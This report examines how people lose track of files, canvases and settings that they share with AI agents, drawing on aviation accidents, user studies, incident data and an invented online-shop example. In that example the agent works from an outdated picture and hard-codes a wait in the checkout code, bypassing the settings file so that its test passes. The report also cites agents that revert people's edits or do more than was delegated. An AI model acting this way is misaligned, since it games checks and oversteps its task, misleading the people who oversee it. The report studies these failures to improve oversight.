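# How people lose track of a situation that they and an AI agent can both change

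## What it means to keep an overview when an AI agent also acts

An AI agent takes a series of actions towards a goal, whereas a plain chatbot only answers. An agent given a fault to fix in a program opens files, changes some lines, runs the program, reads the error messages and tries again. In *Visioning Human–Agentic AI Teaming*, a commentary on teams of people and agents, Lou, Lu and colleagues (2026) say that agents differ from older AI partly because their path isn't set in advance, since each intermediate result can change the plan.

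AI agents now often act in places where a person is also working. A shared environment is anything whose state both the person and the agent can change. Its state is its condition at a given moment, such as the text of every file, the position of every box on a page or the speed of a car. A person has an overview of a shared environment while they correctly understand its state, who changed it and what is likely to happen next. When their understanding no longer matches the environment, they have lost the overview, and they may not notice for some time.

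### Folders, browsers and canvases

The most familiar case is probably a project folder, the directory that holds a program's source code, tests and settings. A coding agent reads and changes files there while the programmer has the same folder open in an editor.

Other agents click, type and fill in forms in a person's browser or desktop session, and the person can also use the mouse at any point. *When to Hand Off, When to Work Together* (Son, Kim et al., 2026) mentions two systems, CowPilot and Orca, that let people take control of a web task partway through. When the CowPilot agent resumes, it works from a record of what the person did in the meantime.

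The design canvas has changed fastest in 2026. Figma, a design tool in which several people can draw on one canvas at once, opened that canvas to outside agents in March. @IT's *AIエージェントが「Figma」でデザインを作成・編集可能に “意図しないUI生成”を防ぐ仕組みとは* (2026) lists among them Claude Code, Codex and GitHub Copilot CLI, which are better known for work in project folders. In May Figma announced its own agent. Fast Company's *Figma's new agentic design tool is like getting an ultra-fast coworker* describes users who switch between typing commands and moving things by hand. According to heise online's *Figma expands screen design app with AI agent*, Figma says that designers, developers and product managers can work in parallel with several agents on one workspace and keep track of the changes, though the claim about keeping track is the company's own promise. *Figma's AI agent is live, what NZ website buyers should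 ask* (McSaveney, 2026) reports that the agent left its test phase on 6 October.

Apart from speed, sharing an environment with AI agents can reduce how much people have to explain. *DocuTeam* (2026) describes a system in which several agents follow a document and respond as a person works on it. Its user study suggested that people had less need to brief the agents in a separate conversation, because their own work on the document gave the agents direction.

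### A settings file

Suppose a programmer maintains the software for an online shop. One line in the project's settings file limits the program's wait for the payment service to 30 seconds, after which it gives up.

Some customers complain that a shop has charged them twice, and the programmer asks a coding agent to find and fix the bug. The agent reads the checkout code and then the payment timeout in the settings file, because the program must not send a second payment request while the first may still succeed. While the agent is writing its repair, the programmer turns to another complaint, about a checkout page that seems to freeze, and lowers the timeout in the settings file from 30 seconds to 10.

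Nobody has done anything unreasonable so far. The programmer knows about the 10 but has only a rough idea of what the agent is doing. The agent has read the file once and saw 30.

### Sharing control and trading it

The usual terms for how a person and a machine work on the same job come from research on underwater robots. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, wrote about machines that a human operator controls from a distance with a computer's help. In their terms, a person and a computer share control when they are "working on the same task at the same time", and trade control when they work on it at different times and hand it over in between.

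In *Shared control versus traded control in driving*, de Winter, Petermeijer and Abbink (2022) debate which of the two arrangements is better. Under traded control, the driver hands over a task and takes it back when necessary. Adaptive cruise control works this way, keeping a safe distance from the car in front while the driver watches, ready to use the pedals again. Under shared control, the driver and the car do the task together, as when some cars nudge the steering wheel to stay in the lane while the driver's hands are on it. A driver can share the steering and trade the following distance at the same time, so the terms usually describe only part of the work.

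People often use "shared control" to mean any imperfect automation that still needs a human. De Winter and colleagues object because much of what people call shared control is a person watching a machine do the task, which is traded control. They also exclude systems that only warn or advise, because the person still acts alone.

People both trade and share control with AI agents. A programmer who sends off an agent, waits, and then reads through its changes is trading control. A designer who adjusts the spacing of a web page while an agent fills in the same page is sharing it. The settings file is harder to classify. Two parties are working at the same time, but one is fixing a double charge and the other is speeding up a page. They share control if the task is "get the shop working", but not if each errand counts as its own task, even though both errands depend on the same line of the file.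 The second description is misleading for the question of overview, because what matters there is whether both can change the same state during the same period, whatever each is trying to do.

A driver who shares the steering with a machine also feels its push through the wheel as it happens, whereas a programmer who shares a folder with an agent gets no such physical signal when the agent saves a file.

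### Situation awareness and mode awareness

Researchers who study pilots, drivers and other operators call having the right picture of a situation "situation awareness". The human-factors researcher Mica Endsley defined it in 1988 as having three levels: perceiving what is there, understanding what it means, and foreseeing what will happen next. *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), a review by an expert committee of the US National Academies, opens its chapter on the subject with her definition.

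De Winter and colleagues illustrate the levels with a parked car:

- Perceiving: the driver sees that its front wheel points outwards.
- Understanding: the driver realises that the car might pull out.
- Foreseeing: the driver expects to have to brake.

The same levels apply to the programmer at the online shop. Perceiving means noticing that the agent has changed the checkout code, understanding means recognizing that the new code relies on the waiting time, and foreseeing means expecting trouble if someone changes that time. Each step can fail even when the one before it has succeeded. A programmer may well look at every line an agent has changed and still not understand what the changes do together.

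Researchers measure awareness separately from performance, because lost awareness can't explain a mistake if the mistake is the only sign of it. De Winter and colleagues describe tests that freeze a simulation partway through and check what the person has taken in. In real settings, researchers can question people as they work or track their eyes. The National Academies committee cites a review by Endsley that found 47 studies in which such measures predicted performance. This count includes only studies that found the link, so it supports the idea that awareness matters but doesn't show how reliably the measures predict performance.

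Mode awareness is a narrower concept that means knowing which rules or settings the automation is currently following. A driver lacks it when they let go of the wheel believing that lane-keeping is on when it is off. A mode error is an action that would suit one mode but is taken while the machine is in another. De Winter and colleagues note that such errors become more likely when a machine has many modes and when it can switch between them without a command. In their much-cited 1995 paper, *How in the World Did We Ever Get into That Mode?*, Sarter and Woods argue that flexible automation requires the person supervising it to know more about the system and to keep track of which mode is active and what the machine is doing in it.

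Agents also have modes. The same coding agent may ask permission before every change in one setting and make changes without asking in another, and a person who has the wrong setting in mind will be surprised by what they find in the folder. Lou and colleagues argue that less visible changes matter too. An updated model, new instructions from the supplier, access to more tools or a longer memory can all alter how an agent behaves from one session to the next, sometimes without the user's knowledge. Their argument is theoretical, and they don't measure how often this happens. But if they are right, a person can know every visible setting and still misjudge what the agent will do.

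### Why this is harder than supervising a machine

Most of the evidence on losing track of automation comes from traded control, as de Winter and colleagues point out, and there the person is mainly a supervisor. Apart from the changing surroundings of the car or aircraft, the supervisor has one source of change to watch. A driver who has handed over the pedals, for example, needs no effort to work out whether they or the car just braked.

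In a shared environment, the person's changes and the agent's end up mixed in one state. Anyone who opens the shop's settings file now will find a 10 there, but unless somebody has kept a record, they can't tell from the file who put it there or why. The programmer remembers this edit, but that memory will be less useful after an afternoon of small edits by both the programmer and the agent.

The other difference is that the agent also plans from a picture, which the person can make out of date. The agent's "picture" here means the file contents, notes and instructions it has to work from, and implies nothing about inner experience. Lindley, Burlin and colleagues at Microsoft Research make the same reservation in *Shared Understanding in Human–AI Teams* (2026) when they write that an agent "understands" something. The agent's picture still has 30 where the programmer has put 10, while the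 agent's edits to the checkout code are making the programmer's memory of it out of date. A supervisor who has looked away can catch up by looking back, but when the programmer looks back, that updates only the programmer's picture.

Engineers have tried for some time to make machines keep track of what people change. *Shared resource control between human and computer* describes a simple planning program that operates a remote robot arm that a person can also move. The program monitors the person's actions for anything that changes its assumed state of the world. It warns the person when an action would undo a goal the program has already achieved, and it makes a new plan after the person intervenes.

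An agent that cannot tell a person's changes from its own can do damage, as Son and colleagues found with the first design agent they built. It compared the Figma canvas before and after each of its steps, but did not separate out what the designer had changed. Sometimes it misread or reverted what the designer had just done, and designers who ran into this stopped stepping in while it was working. Ten professionals took part, each for about an hour and a half, so the study shows that the problem occurs but not how common it is.

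The National Academies committee, which was considering military operations, reached a similar view by reasoning. When tasks can pass back and forth between people and AI systems, both sides have to keep updating their knowledge of the current goals, who is doing what and how each task is progressing. The committee expected that this knowledge could easily differ between them, since people and AI systems take in different information and interpret it differently.

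Lindley and colleagues argue that it is not enough for the programmer and the agent to have access to the same folder. A plan or specification can stay unchanged in the folder while its significance for the work shifts, and an agent that follows it faithfully will then be following something the team has moved on from. They base this on earlier research, two teams they studied and their own work with agents, and they call the cases illustrative. The settings file fits their argument. If the agent looks at the file again, it can read that the number is now 10. Unless someone has written it down, the agent can't read there that the programmer chose 10 to deal with a frozen page, or whether 30 would still be acceptable.

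Some proposals for keeping an overview separate the person's work from the agent's, by having them take turns or giving each its own copy. Others have them work at the same time, with each able to see the other's changes. Some would slow the agent to a pace that a person can follow, and others would have the person check the results instead of following each change.

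## How a person loses track when someone else can change things too

### Two pictures of one file

The online shop is an invented example, and in this version the agent edits the settings file too. While still looking for the cause of the double charges, the agent finds that the payment service sometimes takes 45 seconds to confirm a payment. The shop's program stops waiting after 30 seconds and sends a second request, so the customer pays twice. The agent decides to raise the timeout to 60 seconds. The programmer has the same file open to lower the timeout because of the complaint about the freezing checkout page, but hasn't changed it yet.

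| Time | Event | Timeout in the file | Programmer's picture | Agent's picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10:00 | The programmer opens the settings file | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| 10:04 | The agent changes the timeout | 60 | 30 | 60 |
| 10:09 | The programmer switches on an error log further down the file and saves | 30 | 30 | 60 |
| 10:11 | The agent's test fails | 30 | 30 | 60 |
| 10:15 | The agent "repairs" the checkout code, which is in a different file | 30 | 30 | 60 |

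At 10:04 the programmer's picture becomes out of date through no mistake of their own. The screen doesn't show the change because the editor window still holds the text it loaded at 10:00. People update their picture of a shared environment only when they look at it, so the picture leaves out whatever the agent does between looks. A faster agent does more in that time.

At 10:09 the programmer saves the file to add a line for an error log. The editor saves the whole file, which replaces the agent's 60 with the old 30. Database engineers call this a lost update, which happens when one party overwrites another's change while working from an older version. The programmer is now right again that the file contains 30, but still lacks an overview, because they don't know that the file ever held a 60 or that their own save removed it.

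Nothing in the file shows who set the value to 30. If the agent reread the file, it would have to guess whether its edit to 60 had failed, the programmer had rejected it, or somebody had overwritten it by accident. If the programmer rejected it, the agent should leave the number alone and ask. Otherwise it should probably restore the 60. To choose correctly, the agent needs attribution, which means knowing whether the person or the agent made each change. Version-control software, which stores a project's history, records a name with each batch of changes that someone commits. It records no name for uncommitted edits, and when an agent commits from the programmer's account, the software records the programmer's name.

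In the example, the agent doesn't reread the file. Its test uses a simulated payment service that responds after 45 seconds, and the test fails because the program still times out after 30. But the agent's record of the session shows a 60-second timeout, so that problem appears to be fixed already. The agent searches the checkout code for another cause and adds a fixed 60-second wait there, which bypasses the settings file and makes the test pass.

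The agent based that repair on its own outdated picture of the situation, and the repair does more harm than the lost update, which someone could have undone by typing one number. The timeout in the settings file no longer has any effect. When the programmer finally lowers it to 10, the checkout page can freeze for even longer than before, and the programmer starts looking for a fault in a file that has none.

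Several ordinary precautions would break this chain. Many code editors reload a changed file or warn before overwriting it, and a careful agent would check the settings again after the test failed. *Personal Systems*, a blog post about working with agents, reports that without such a check, an agent doesn't know someone has modified a file until its next edit to that file fails, and then it guesses at what happened. Agents often edit by find and replace, so the edit fails when the text they are looking for is no longer there. This is one user's experience, not a test of many tools. In the shop, the agent doesn't get even that clue, because its next edit is in a different file.

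*Alert of the Second Decision-maker* (2023), an introduction to conflict between people and AI, describes a similar sequence in general terms. The person and the AI observe something differently, interpret it differently, and then act at cross purposes. The results of their actions affect what each observes next, as when the programmer's save at 10:09 made the agent's test fail at 10:11. According to the paper, conflict also usually doesn't arise when people and AI work "independently and separately". In the shop, the person and the agent had separate tasks and still collided, so their files would have to be separate too.

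### When a person's own action changes what the machine does

The programmer never told the agent to touch the checkout code, but their save at 10:09 led it to do so. Aviation researchers have spent decades studying a closely related problem, in which a pilot does something and the automation responds by changing its own behaviour in a way the pilot neither asked for nor noticed.

Sarter and Woods (1995) attributed mode errors to designers who add modes to a machine without helping people keep track of them. In *Team play with a powerful and independent agent*, Woods and Sarter (1997) looked at pilots' experience with the Airbus A320. They used "automation surprise" to describe the moment when the automation takes an action the pilot didn't expect, or fails to take one the pilot did expect.

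*Learning from Automation Surprises and "Going Sour" Accidents* (Woods and Sarter, 1998) describes how pilots lose track of what the automation is doing. Sometimes the pilot makes a mode error. In other cases the system changes mode indirectly, based on its interpretation of the pilot's inputs, its internal logic and the conditions it senses, so the pilot helps cause a change without choosing it. The paper paraphrases one complaint from pilots as "Unless you stare at it, changes can creep in."

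Crews generally discovered the gap from the aircraft's odd behavior rather than from their displays. The aircraft might, for example, fly through the altitude where it should have levelled off, and by then they might have little time to recover. The programmer is in much the same position when the checkout page keeps freezing after the timeout has come down to 10.

According to Woods and Sarter, the potential for surprise is greatest when three conditions coincide:

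- The automation acts without an immediately preceding instruction.
- The user has gaps in their understanding of how it behaves in different situations.
- It gives weak feedback about what it is doing and will do next.

A coding agent meets the first condition by design, since people use it to avoid giving an instruction for every step. The second condition is hard to avoid when the agent's path isn't fixed in advance. Designers can therefore do the most about the third condition, feedback.

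Their evidence comes from simulator studies, surveys, incident reports and conversations with crews, so it doesn't rest on a few famous crashes. They found that most of these breakdowns had no serious consequences in everyday flying, and they credit this largely to the crews' skill. An office worker with a new agent may not have comparable skill, though the stakes are usually lower.

### China Airlines Flight 140

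On 26 April 1994 an Airbus A300 from Taipei crashed while trying to land at Nagoya in Japan, killing 264 of the 271 people on board. The crew and the autopilot had been working against each other, moving different parts of the tail.

Two surfaces on an A300's tail raise and lower the nose. The elevator moves when a pilot pushes or pulls the control wheel. The horizontal stabilizer, which has about three times the area, sets the trim, which lets the aircraft hold its attitude without constant pressure on the wheel. When the autopilot is on, it adjusts the stabilizer.

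In *Airbus 300B4-622R*, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) reconstructs the approach. The first officer was flying by hand. At about 1,000 feet, he accidentally triggered a lever that selects go-around mode, which is for breaking off a landing and climbing away. The engines sped up and the aircraft levelled off above its descent path. The captain noticed and told him to disengage the mode and get back down to the path. The first officer pushed the wheel forward to descend, but while doing so he also switched on the autopilot, which came on in go-around mode and began to trim the aircraft for a climb.

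For about 30 seconds, the first officer pushed the nose down with the elevator while the autopilot pushed it up with the stabilizer. The stabilizer went all the way to its nose-up limit, and his growing push on the wheel hid how far out of line the two surfaces were. He tried the switch that normally relieves the force on the wheel, but it doesn't work while the autopilot is on. The autopilot disengaged at about 700 feet, and the stabilizer stayed where it was. The aircraft was slowing down, so an automatic protection against stalling added thrust, which lifted the nose further because the engines hang below the wings.

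The captain then took the controls, and the resistance of the wheel surprised him. When he gave up on the landing and tried to climb away, the extra thrust pitched the aircraft up steeply. It stalled at about 1,700 feet and fell.

The rule for overriding the autopilot matters most here. In most modes, pushing the wheel with more than 15 kilograms of force disconnected the autopilot, but Airbus had made an exception for the landing and go-around modes. In those modes, the pilot's push could overrule the autopilot on the elevator, but the autopilot still controlled the stabilizer and trimmed it against the push, however hard the pilot pushed. An action that usually gives the pilot control therefore made this autopilot trim further in the opposite direction. One of the design assumptions the FAA lists behind the accident is that crews would not push against an engaged autopilot for long.

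Japan's Aircraft Accident Investigation Commission, in its *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report 96-5* (1996), found that neither pilot sufficiently understood the mode change or the override. It considered that unclear descriptions in the manufacturer's manual had contributed, although the manual did contain a caution about this risk. It also found that nothing in the cockpit alerted the crew "directly and actively" as the aircraft went out of trim. There were indicators and trim wheels, but a pilot looking ahead couldn't see them, and it was night. The sound that can accompany stabilizer movement was off because the autopilot was on.

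The pilots could feel a push through the wheel, as a driver who shares the steering can. The Nagoya crash shows that this isn't always enough, because the pilots couldn't tell from the force where it came from.

Lost awareness doesn't explain the whole accident. The Commission named twelve factors that acted as a chain or in combination, including poor coordination between the pilots and the captain's delay in taking over. What the pilots knew also has to be partly inferred from what they did. The FAA, for instance, takes the captain's only brief use of the trim switch as a sign that he was unaware of the stabilizer's position.

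Earlier incidents make it harder to blame one crew. The FAA describes two involving A300s. In 1985 a crew pushed down against an autopilot that was holding an altitude, and in 1989, near Helsinki, a captain triggered the same lever by accident and then pushed forward. In both cases the autopilot trimmed the other way. In June 1993 Airbus offered a software change that would disconnect the autopilot if a pilot pushed hard in go-around mode above 400 feet, but classed it as "recommended". China Airlines put it off until later maintenance. After the crash the authorities made it compulsory.

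The Aircraft Accident Investigation Commission recommended better training, but it thought routine training could only partly prepare a crew for such a situation. It therefore asked for a review of the automation's design that took account of how people think in an emergency.

A person and an AI agent, like a pilot and an autopilot, can both correct one state, each treating the other's correction as a disturbance. Engineers could find and remove the exception in the autopilot's fixed rule, but no comparable rule determines what a coding agent does after a person's edit. When the programmer saves a change, the agent might reread the settings, ask a question or rewrite the checkout code. A programmer usually has longer than 30 seconds to react, though, and can often undo the damage.

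*Automation Confusion* (Cimolino, Chen and colleagues, 2023) recounts the 2018 crash of Lion Air flight 610. The plane, a Boeing 737 Max, had a system called MCAS that forced the nose down when a single sensor indicated that it was too high. Nobody had told pilots about MCAS or trained them on it. Faulty sensor readings set it off, and the crew couldn't disengage it. The first officer at Nagoya could in principle have worked out which mode he was in, but the Lion Air crew could hardly attribute the movement to a system they had no reason to suspect existed.

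### Who did that?

None of the pilots at Nagoya survived to explain what they thought they were controlling, but researchers can ask people who play a video game. Asking players was the main part of the study by Cimolino and colleagues. They gave ten adults, who had each played less than 100 hours of video games in their lives, two simple games in which software did part of the playing. The researchers use "automation confusion" to mean players' confusion about what they control and what the software controls.

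The first game was a version of rock, paper, scissors between two ninjas. If the player pressed the space bar, their ninja used a sword. Otherwise the software chose a bomb or a dart. In the second game, an explorer ran and jumped through caves on its own. The player could press the space bar to make it use a whip, a rope or a bomb, and the software chose which. Each game had a tutorial, and icons showed players what their character was about to do. They played each game for about 15 minutes while thinking aloud, and the researchers interviewed them afterwards.

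Nine of the ten players became confused about the controls of at least one game. Some thought they had caused things the software did. Five believed at some point that they could make the explorer jump, which only the software could do. One player guessed that the "b" key would produce a bomb. She pressed it, the software happened to choose the bomb, and she took this as proof.

Another player made the opposite error. She pressed the space bar expecting a bomb, got a sword, and concluded that she probably controlled neither ninja.

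The first error is easy to make because the software was often doing what the player wanted anyway. The same could happen in the shop if the programmer lowers the timeout to 10 just as the agent speeds up the checkout page for an unrelated reason. The freezing stops, the programmer thinks the new timeout fixed it, and the next time a page freezes they will change the wrong setting.

More information on the screen didn't reliably help. For part of the ninja game, five players mistook the thought bubble beside their own character for a forecast of the opponent's move, even though the icon was visible and correct.

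The study can't show how common such confusion is. All the players were newcomers, and the researchers didn't have them play versions without automation, so some of the confusion may have come from the games themselves. Players also had far less control than a programmer has over a project folder. And the automation was some help. All but one of the players said they would rather play without it, but when the researchers let one of them try the cave game that way, she couldn't get past the first jumps.

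Cimolino and Graham (2022), in *Two Heads Are Better Than One*, survey 55 systems in which a person and an AI share control, and observe that good cooperation can blur the line between their actions. Their example is an armband that electrically stimulates the muscles so that the wearer can catch a falling ruler. Its designers delay the stimulation so that the wearer still feels they made the catch. Blurring that line does no harm when the whole job is one catch, but in a project folder, a person who doesn't know which changes are their own can't tell which ones they are free to undo.

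### Why people stop stepping in

Three of the ten players became so frustrated that they stopped trying to make sense of what they saw. One of them kept pressing the space bar because she believed it would always make her win, and she often didn't notice when she lost.

Professional designers withdrew in a milder way in the first study by Son and colleagues, where the agent sometimes undid their edits on a Figma canvas. The study's starting conditions were good. The agent worked in small visible steps, up to ten rounds per request, and a floating character on the canvas showed where it was working. The designers all had experience with Figma and with design agents, and they could point at objects while speaking their instructions. They had 15 minutes to make one section of a web page and 25 minutes to make a whole page, followed by an interview.

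As intended, the visible steps let all ten designers anticipate what the agent would do next, and several noticed while it was still working that it had misunderstood the task. Eight said that watching made them more aware of how they wanted things done, which created natural moments to step in. One said, "I wanted to just jump in and show it."

The agent couldn't tell who had made each edit, so it might see a designer's edit as a departure from its plan. The designers who ran into this saved their ideas for the interview instead.

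This suggests a loop, which has the following steps:

1. The person makes a change while the agent is working.
2. The agent can't attribute the change, and it undoes or misreads it.
3. The person stops making changes and leaves the agent to finish.
4. The work moves on without the person's corrections, and they have less reason to follow it closely.
5. When they next need to step in, they know less about the state of the work, so a useful change is harder to make.

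Son and colleagues observed the first three steps, though a study of ten people can show a pattern but not how often it occurs. The last two steps are an inference, since the study didn't measure what the designers knew after withdrawing. It also gives some reason to doubt them, because designers who weren't editing the canvas often kept watching it. One saw which direction the agent was taking with the top of the page and began to collect reference images for the next section.

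The game study also supports this. Players who deliberately stopped pressing keys and watched for a while found it easier to drop their false beliefs about the controls. Withdrawal is probably harmful only when the person stops watching as well as acting. Human-factors researchers call such a person "out of the loop", and they have run experiments on whether taking part prevents this.

The designers' caution came partly from experience with other agents, which six of the ten said had already made them reluctant to interrupt for fear of derailing the work. A designer who has learned this from one tool may never test whether the next one handles their edits better. The researchers then built a second agent, CLEO, which keeps the designer's actions apart from its own.

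The loop is also hard for the supplier to see. A designer who has given up on making changes leaves the same record as one who is happy with the agent's work, because in both cases the agent runs to the end without interruption.

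## Why a faster agent makes the loss worse

People can lose track of an agent that works at their own pace. The agent in the online shop changed the settings file only once in nine minutes, and the programmer still overwrote that change without seeing it. A faster agent makes the problem worse because unread changes pile up, the person's memory goes out of date sooner, and the person has less time to stop a mistake. The person can read the changes they missed and check the current state, but neither helps once the agent has permanently deleted something.

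### Unread changes pile up

Suppose an agent makes 6 changes a minute, and a person who does nothing else can read 1.5 a minute. (The numbers are invented to keep the arithmetic easy.) Each minute adds 4.5 unread changes, so there are 45 after 10 minutes. If the agent stopped then, the person would need another 30 minutes, the catch-up time, to read them all.

The time a person needs to catch up after the agents stop is T × (a/r − 1), where T is how long the agents have been working, a is the number of changes they make per minute and r is the number the person reads per minute. If three agents each make 6 changes a minute and the person reads 1.5 a minute, 165 changes are unread after 10 minutes, and catching up takes 110 minutes.

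Someone who reads without a break for those 10 minutes still has 30 minutes of reading left, compared with 40 for someone who ignores the single agent completely, so it would be understandable if people stopped trying to keep up. If the agent makes fewer than 1.5 changes a minute, unread changes don't pile up, and speeding it up somewhat within that limit only takes up more of the person's spare time.

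Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) also argue, in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, that agents produce intermediate actions and outputs faster than users can meaningfully review them. Theirs is a position paper that draws on other people's research and does not measure reading times. An Australian report on systems of several agents, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, lists among its concerns "oversight that saturates faster than humans can intervene". In terms of the arithmetic, oversight saturates when changes arrive faster than the person can read them, and any further work by the agents only adds to the backlog of unread changes.

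### What the person remembers goes out of date

A person pictures the situation as a set of items, such as files, settings and boxes on a canvas, rather than as a pile of changes. If an item changes at random moments but at a steady average rate, the chance that it is still as the person last saw it is e^(−λT), where λ is how often the item changes on average, T is the time since the last look, and e is about 2.718.

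Suppose the agent's 6 changes a minute fall evenly on 60 files. Each file then changes once every 10 minutes on average. Ten minutes after the person looked at a file, there is a 37% chance that it hasn't changed. If the agent works five times as fast, the chance is under 1%.

By the same formula, a person can be 90% sure that a file is unchanged only if they have looked at it within about the last minute at the slower pace, or within the last 13 seconds at the faster one. To stay that sure about all 60 files, they would have to look at about one file per second at the slower pace and nearly five per second at the faster one.

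This matters most to someone who is also making changes. A supervisor's memory of the files can go out of date until it's time to check, but a person who edits the same files relies on that memory with every edit. The programmer in the shop saved the settings file nine minutes after opening it. If that file had been changing 0.1 times a minute, the text on the screen would have had a 41% chance of still matching it.

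Speed helps the agent, since a fast agent can reread a settings file in a moment, provided it checks.

### What the arithmetic leaves out

Most of the simplifications make the problem look worse than it is. An agent that renames something in 40 places makes 40 changes, but a person can take them in at a glance. If only one change in ten matters and the person can tell which one, the agent makes 0.6 important changes a minute and the person can keep up. If the agent rewrites the same paragraph five times, the person needs to read only the last version.

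Agents also pause, for instance while a test runs. An agent that works only half the time averages 3 changes a minute, which cuts the catch-up time after 10 minutes from 30 minutes to 10. Real changes also tend to cluster, so if an agent spends the afternoon on three files, the person's memory of the other 57 stays accurate.

In the model, a change is dealt with once a person has read it. This is too optimistic because some changes, like the agent's 60-second wait in the checkout code, look harmless until the person connects them with another file. The number of such connections can grow faster than the number of changes.

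### How often a person has to look

John Senders developed a theory of how often pilots and other operators need to look at their instruments. *An Investigation of the Visual Sampling Behaviour of Human Observers* (Senders, Elkind and colleagues, 1966) restated the theory and tested it for NASA. If a needle swings back and forth at up to w cycles a second, a person must look at it at least 2w times a second to reconstruct its movement from separate glances. A needle that swings back and forth at most once every 10 seconds needs a look at least every 5 seconds, and one that moves twice as fast needs twice as many looks.

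The theory treats attention as a single channel. When two dials need checking at the same moment, one has to wait, and the person may miss changes on it in the meantime. People also become less certain of a dial's value as they forget what they last read, even if the dial hasn't moved.

In the main experiment, people watched six dials of different speeds while a camera filmed their eyes. Three of the recordings were usable. Faster dials got more looks, but the fastest got about 0.82 looks a second when the theory required 0.96, and the slowest got about 0.22 when it required 0.06. The gap between the looks required and the looks made narrowed in a later experiment with less predictable dials, for which the report gives results from two people.

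During the tests, one dial accidentally failed and stopped moving. The woman watching it looked at it less and less, and after about ten minutes she stopped looking at it altogether. Someone whose agent has been quiet for a while might likewise miss the moment it starts again. This is a guess based on one person's eye movements, and nobody restarted the dial to test whether she would notice.

The factor of two doesn't carry over to files. A needle moves gradually, so someone who looks regularly can work out how it moved in between, but a setting changes all at once. The shop's settings file held a 60 from 10:04 to 10:09, and someone who looked at 10:03 and 10:10 would have found a 30 both times. Unlike the dials, a folder can keep a history, so a person can sometimes recover what they missed. A person also often doesn't need every value, only a warning when something leaves its acceptable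 range. Senders and colleagues thought that most real observers work this way.

### How many agents one person can run

In *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, the robotics researchers Olsen and Goodrich define neglect time as how long a robot can go without attention before its performance drops below an acceptable level. Fan-out is the number of robots one person can run at once. It equals neglect time plus instruction time, divided by instruction time. If a robot needs 2 minutes of instruction and then works alone for 8, one person can run five.

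If the robot moves twice as fast and nothing else changes, it reaches the next obstacle in 4 minutes. The person still needs 2 minutes to work out what it should do, so the fan-out falls to three.

Olsen and Wood, in *Fan-out*, tested this with simulated robots searching a maze. The participants had more robots than they could use and raced one another for prize money. One type of robot stopped at every obstacle, and another bounced off and tried to continue. The researchers varied the speed and counted how many robots were moving on average:

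| Speed | Robots that stop at obstacles | Robots that bounce off |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.54 | 4.44 |
| 6 | 1.21 | 3.11 |
| 9 | 0.89 | 1.97 |
| 12 | not tested | 1.82 |
| 15 | not tested | 1.62 |

At speed 9, people couldn't keep even one of the simpler robots moving all the time. Multiplying the speed by the number of moving robots gives a rough measure of the ground they covered together. Tripling the speed from 3 to 9 barely raised this measure for the simpler robots, from 7.6 to 8.0. For the bouncing robots, a fivefold increase in speed less than doubled it, from about 13 to 24.

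More capable robots have the opposite effect. In an earlier race at a single speed, average fan-out was 1.46 for the robots that stop, 2.94 for those that bounce and 5.11 for a third type that planned its own route around obstacles. The robot results show the effect of speed when ability stays the same. AI agents have become more capable as well as faster, so the results don't show that one person can run fewer of them than before.

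Fan-out also doesn't measure how well a person keeps track of the situation. A coding agent may work well for an hour without help, which counts as a long neglect time, but the programmer's knowledge of the folder is then an hour out of date. By the robot measure, that programmer could still run a dozen agents. The simulated robots also only searched a maze and couldn't change it, whereas agents sharing a folder can change files that the others rely on.

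Olsen and Wood suggest that the time a person spends on each robot has four parts: choosing which robot needs attention, recalling what it was doing, solving its problem and giving the command. The time spent on the first two should grow with the number of robots. In *The Flow Is Gone*, the programmer Julien Danjou describes something similar with coding agents. He had seven sessions open at once, two of them on his company's main project. One needed a decision, another had finished a feature and needed a review, and a third was waiting for permission. He compares the work to air traffic control and says it left him with a "fuzzy mental model" of the code.

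Danjou's example of the harm is a feature that an agent built for his company's product. It worked only if a separate part of the product was switched on, and nothing in the changed lines showed this. Danjou and his team reviewed the code daily but all missed the dependency, and customers ran into the bug. That happened with a single agent, so it's only indirect evidence about speed. Danjou expects seven agents to make such bugs more likely, but he hasn't seen it happen yet. He says he is more productive than ever and would make the same trade again.

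### The time left to stop a mistake

Suppose an agent has misunderstood its task and is five steps away from an action that nobody can undo. At 6 steps a minute, a person has 50 seconds to notice, work out what is wrong and stop it. At 30 steps a minute, they have only 10 seconds, but they still need as much time to think.

The backlog of unread changes shortens this time further. A person who reads 45 waiting changes in order won't reach the newest for half an hour, so they would see a warning sign in it far too late.

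*When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) has the largest collection of real cases. Wang, Zhu and colleagues searched two public databases of AI incidents and kept 695 cases in which something went wrong between a deployed agent and the people using or encountering it. Their definition of an agent is broader than this report's and includes chatbots and voice assistants. They described what went wrong in 200 randomly chosen cases, grouped the descriptions and revised the groups more than sixteen times. Two researchers then separately coded a fifth of the cases and mostly agreed.

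They also sorted the cases by autonomy. In 453 low-autonomy cases, a person was involved in each thing the agent contributed. In the other 242 the agent took the lead, and the person only delegated, approved or watched. One case can fall under several of the 12 failure modes:

| Failure mode | What goes wrong | Cases | High autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unclear agent role | People don't know that it is an AI, or in what role it acts | 88 | 25 |
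| Unclear provenance | People can't tell where information came from or who checked it | 224 | 40 |
| Limited visibility | People can't tell what the agent is doing, has done or will do | 38 | 19 |
| Insufficient control | People can't easily pause, redirect or limit it | 81 | 36 |
| Boundary violation | It does more than people thought they had delegated | 261 | 91 |
| Failure goes undetected | Nobody notices an error before it affects later actions or people | 152 | 38 |
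| No timely intervention | The failure is visible, but there is no real chance to stop it | 60 | 54 |
| Intervention or handoff failure | An attempt to stop it or take over fails | 42 | 17 |
| No effective repair | People can't undo the action or put it right | 42 | 20 |
| Accumulated behavioral drift | Its behaviour moves away from what the user wants | 56 | 13 |
| Overextension of delegated authority | Permission for one purpose spreads to others | 44 | 28 |
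| Unhealthy dependency | People come to depend on it for support, judgment or skills | 54 | 5 |

Every failure mode occurs at both levels of autonomy, and Wang and colleagues conclude that autonomy mainly changes the form a failure takes. What a person can see, stop and undo depends on how much the agent does between the person's check-ins. That amount is the agent's pace multiplied by the time between check-ins, so a faster agent does more even if the person checks in just as often.

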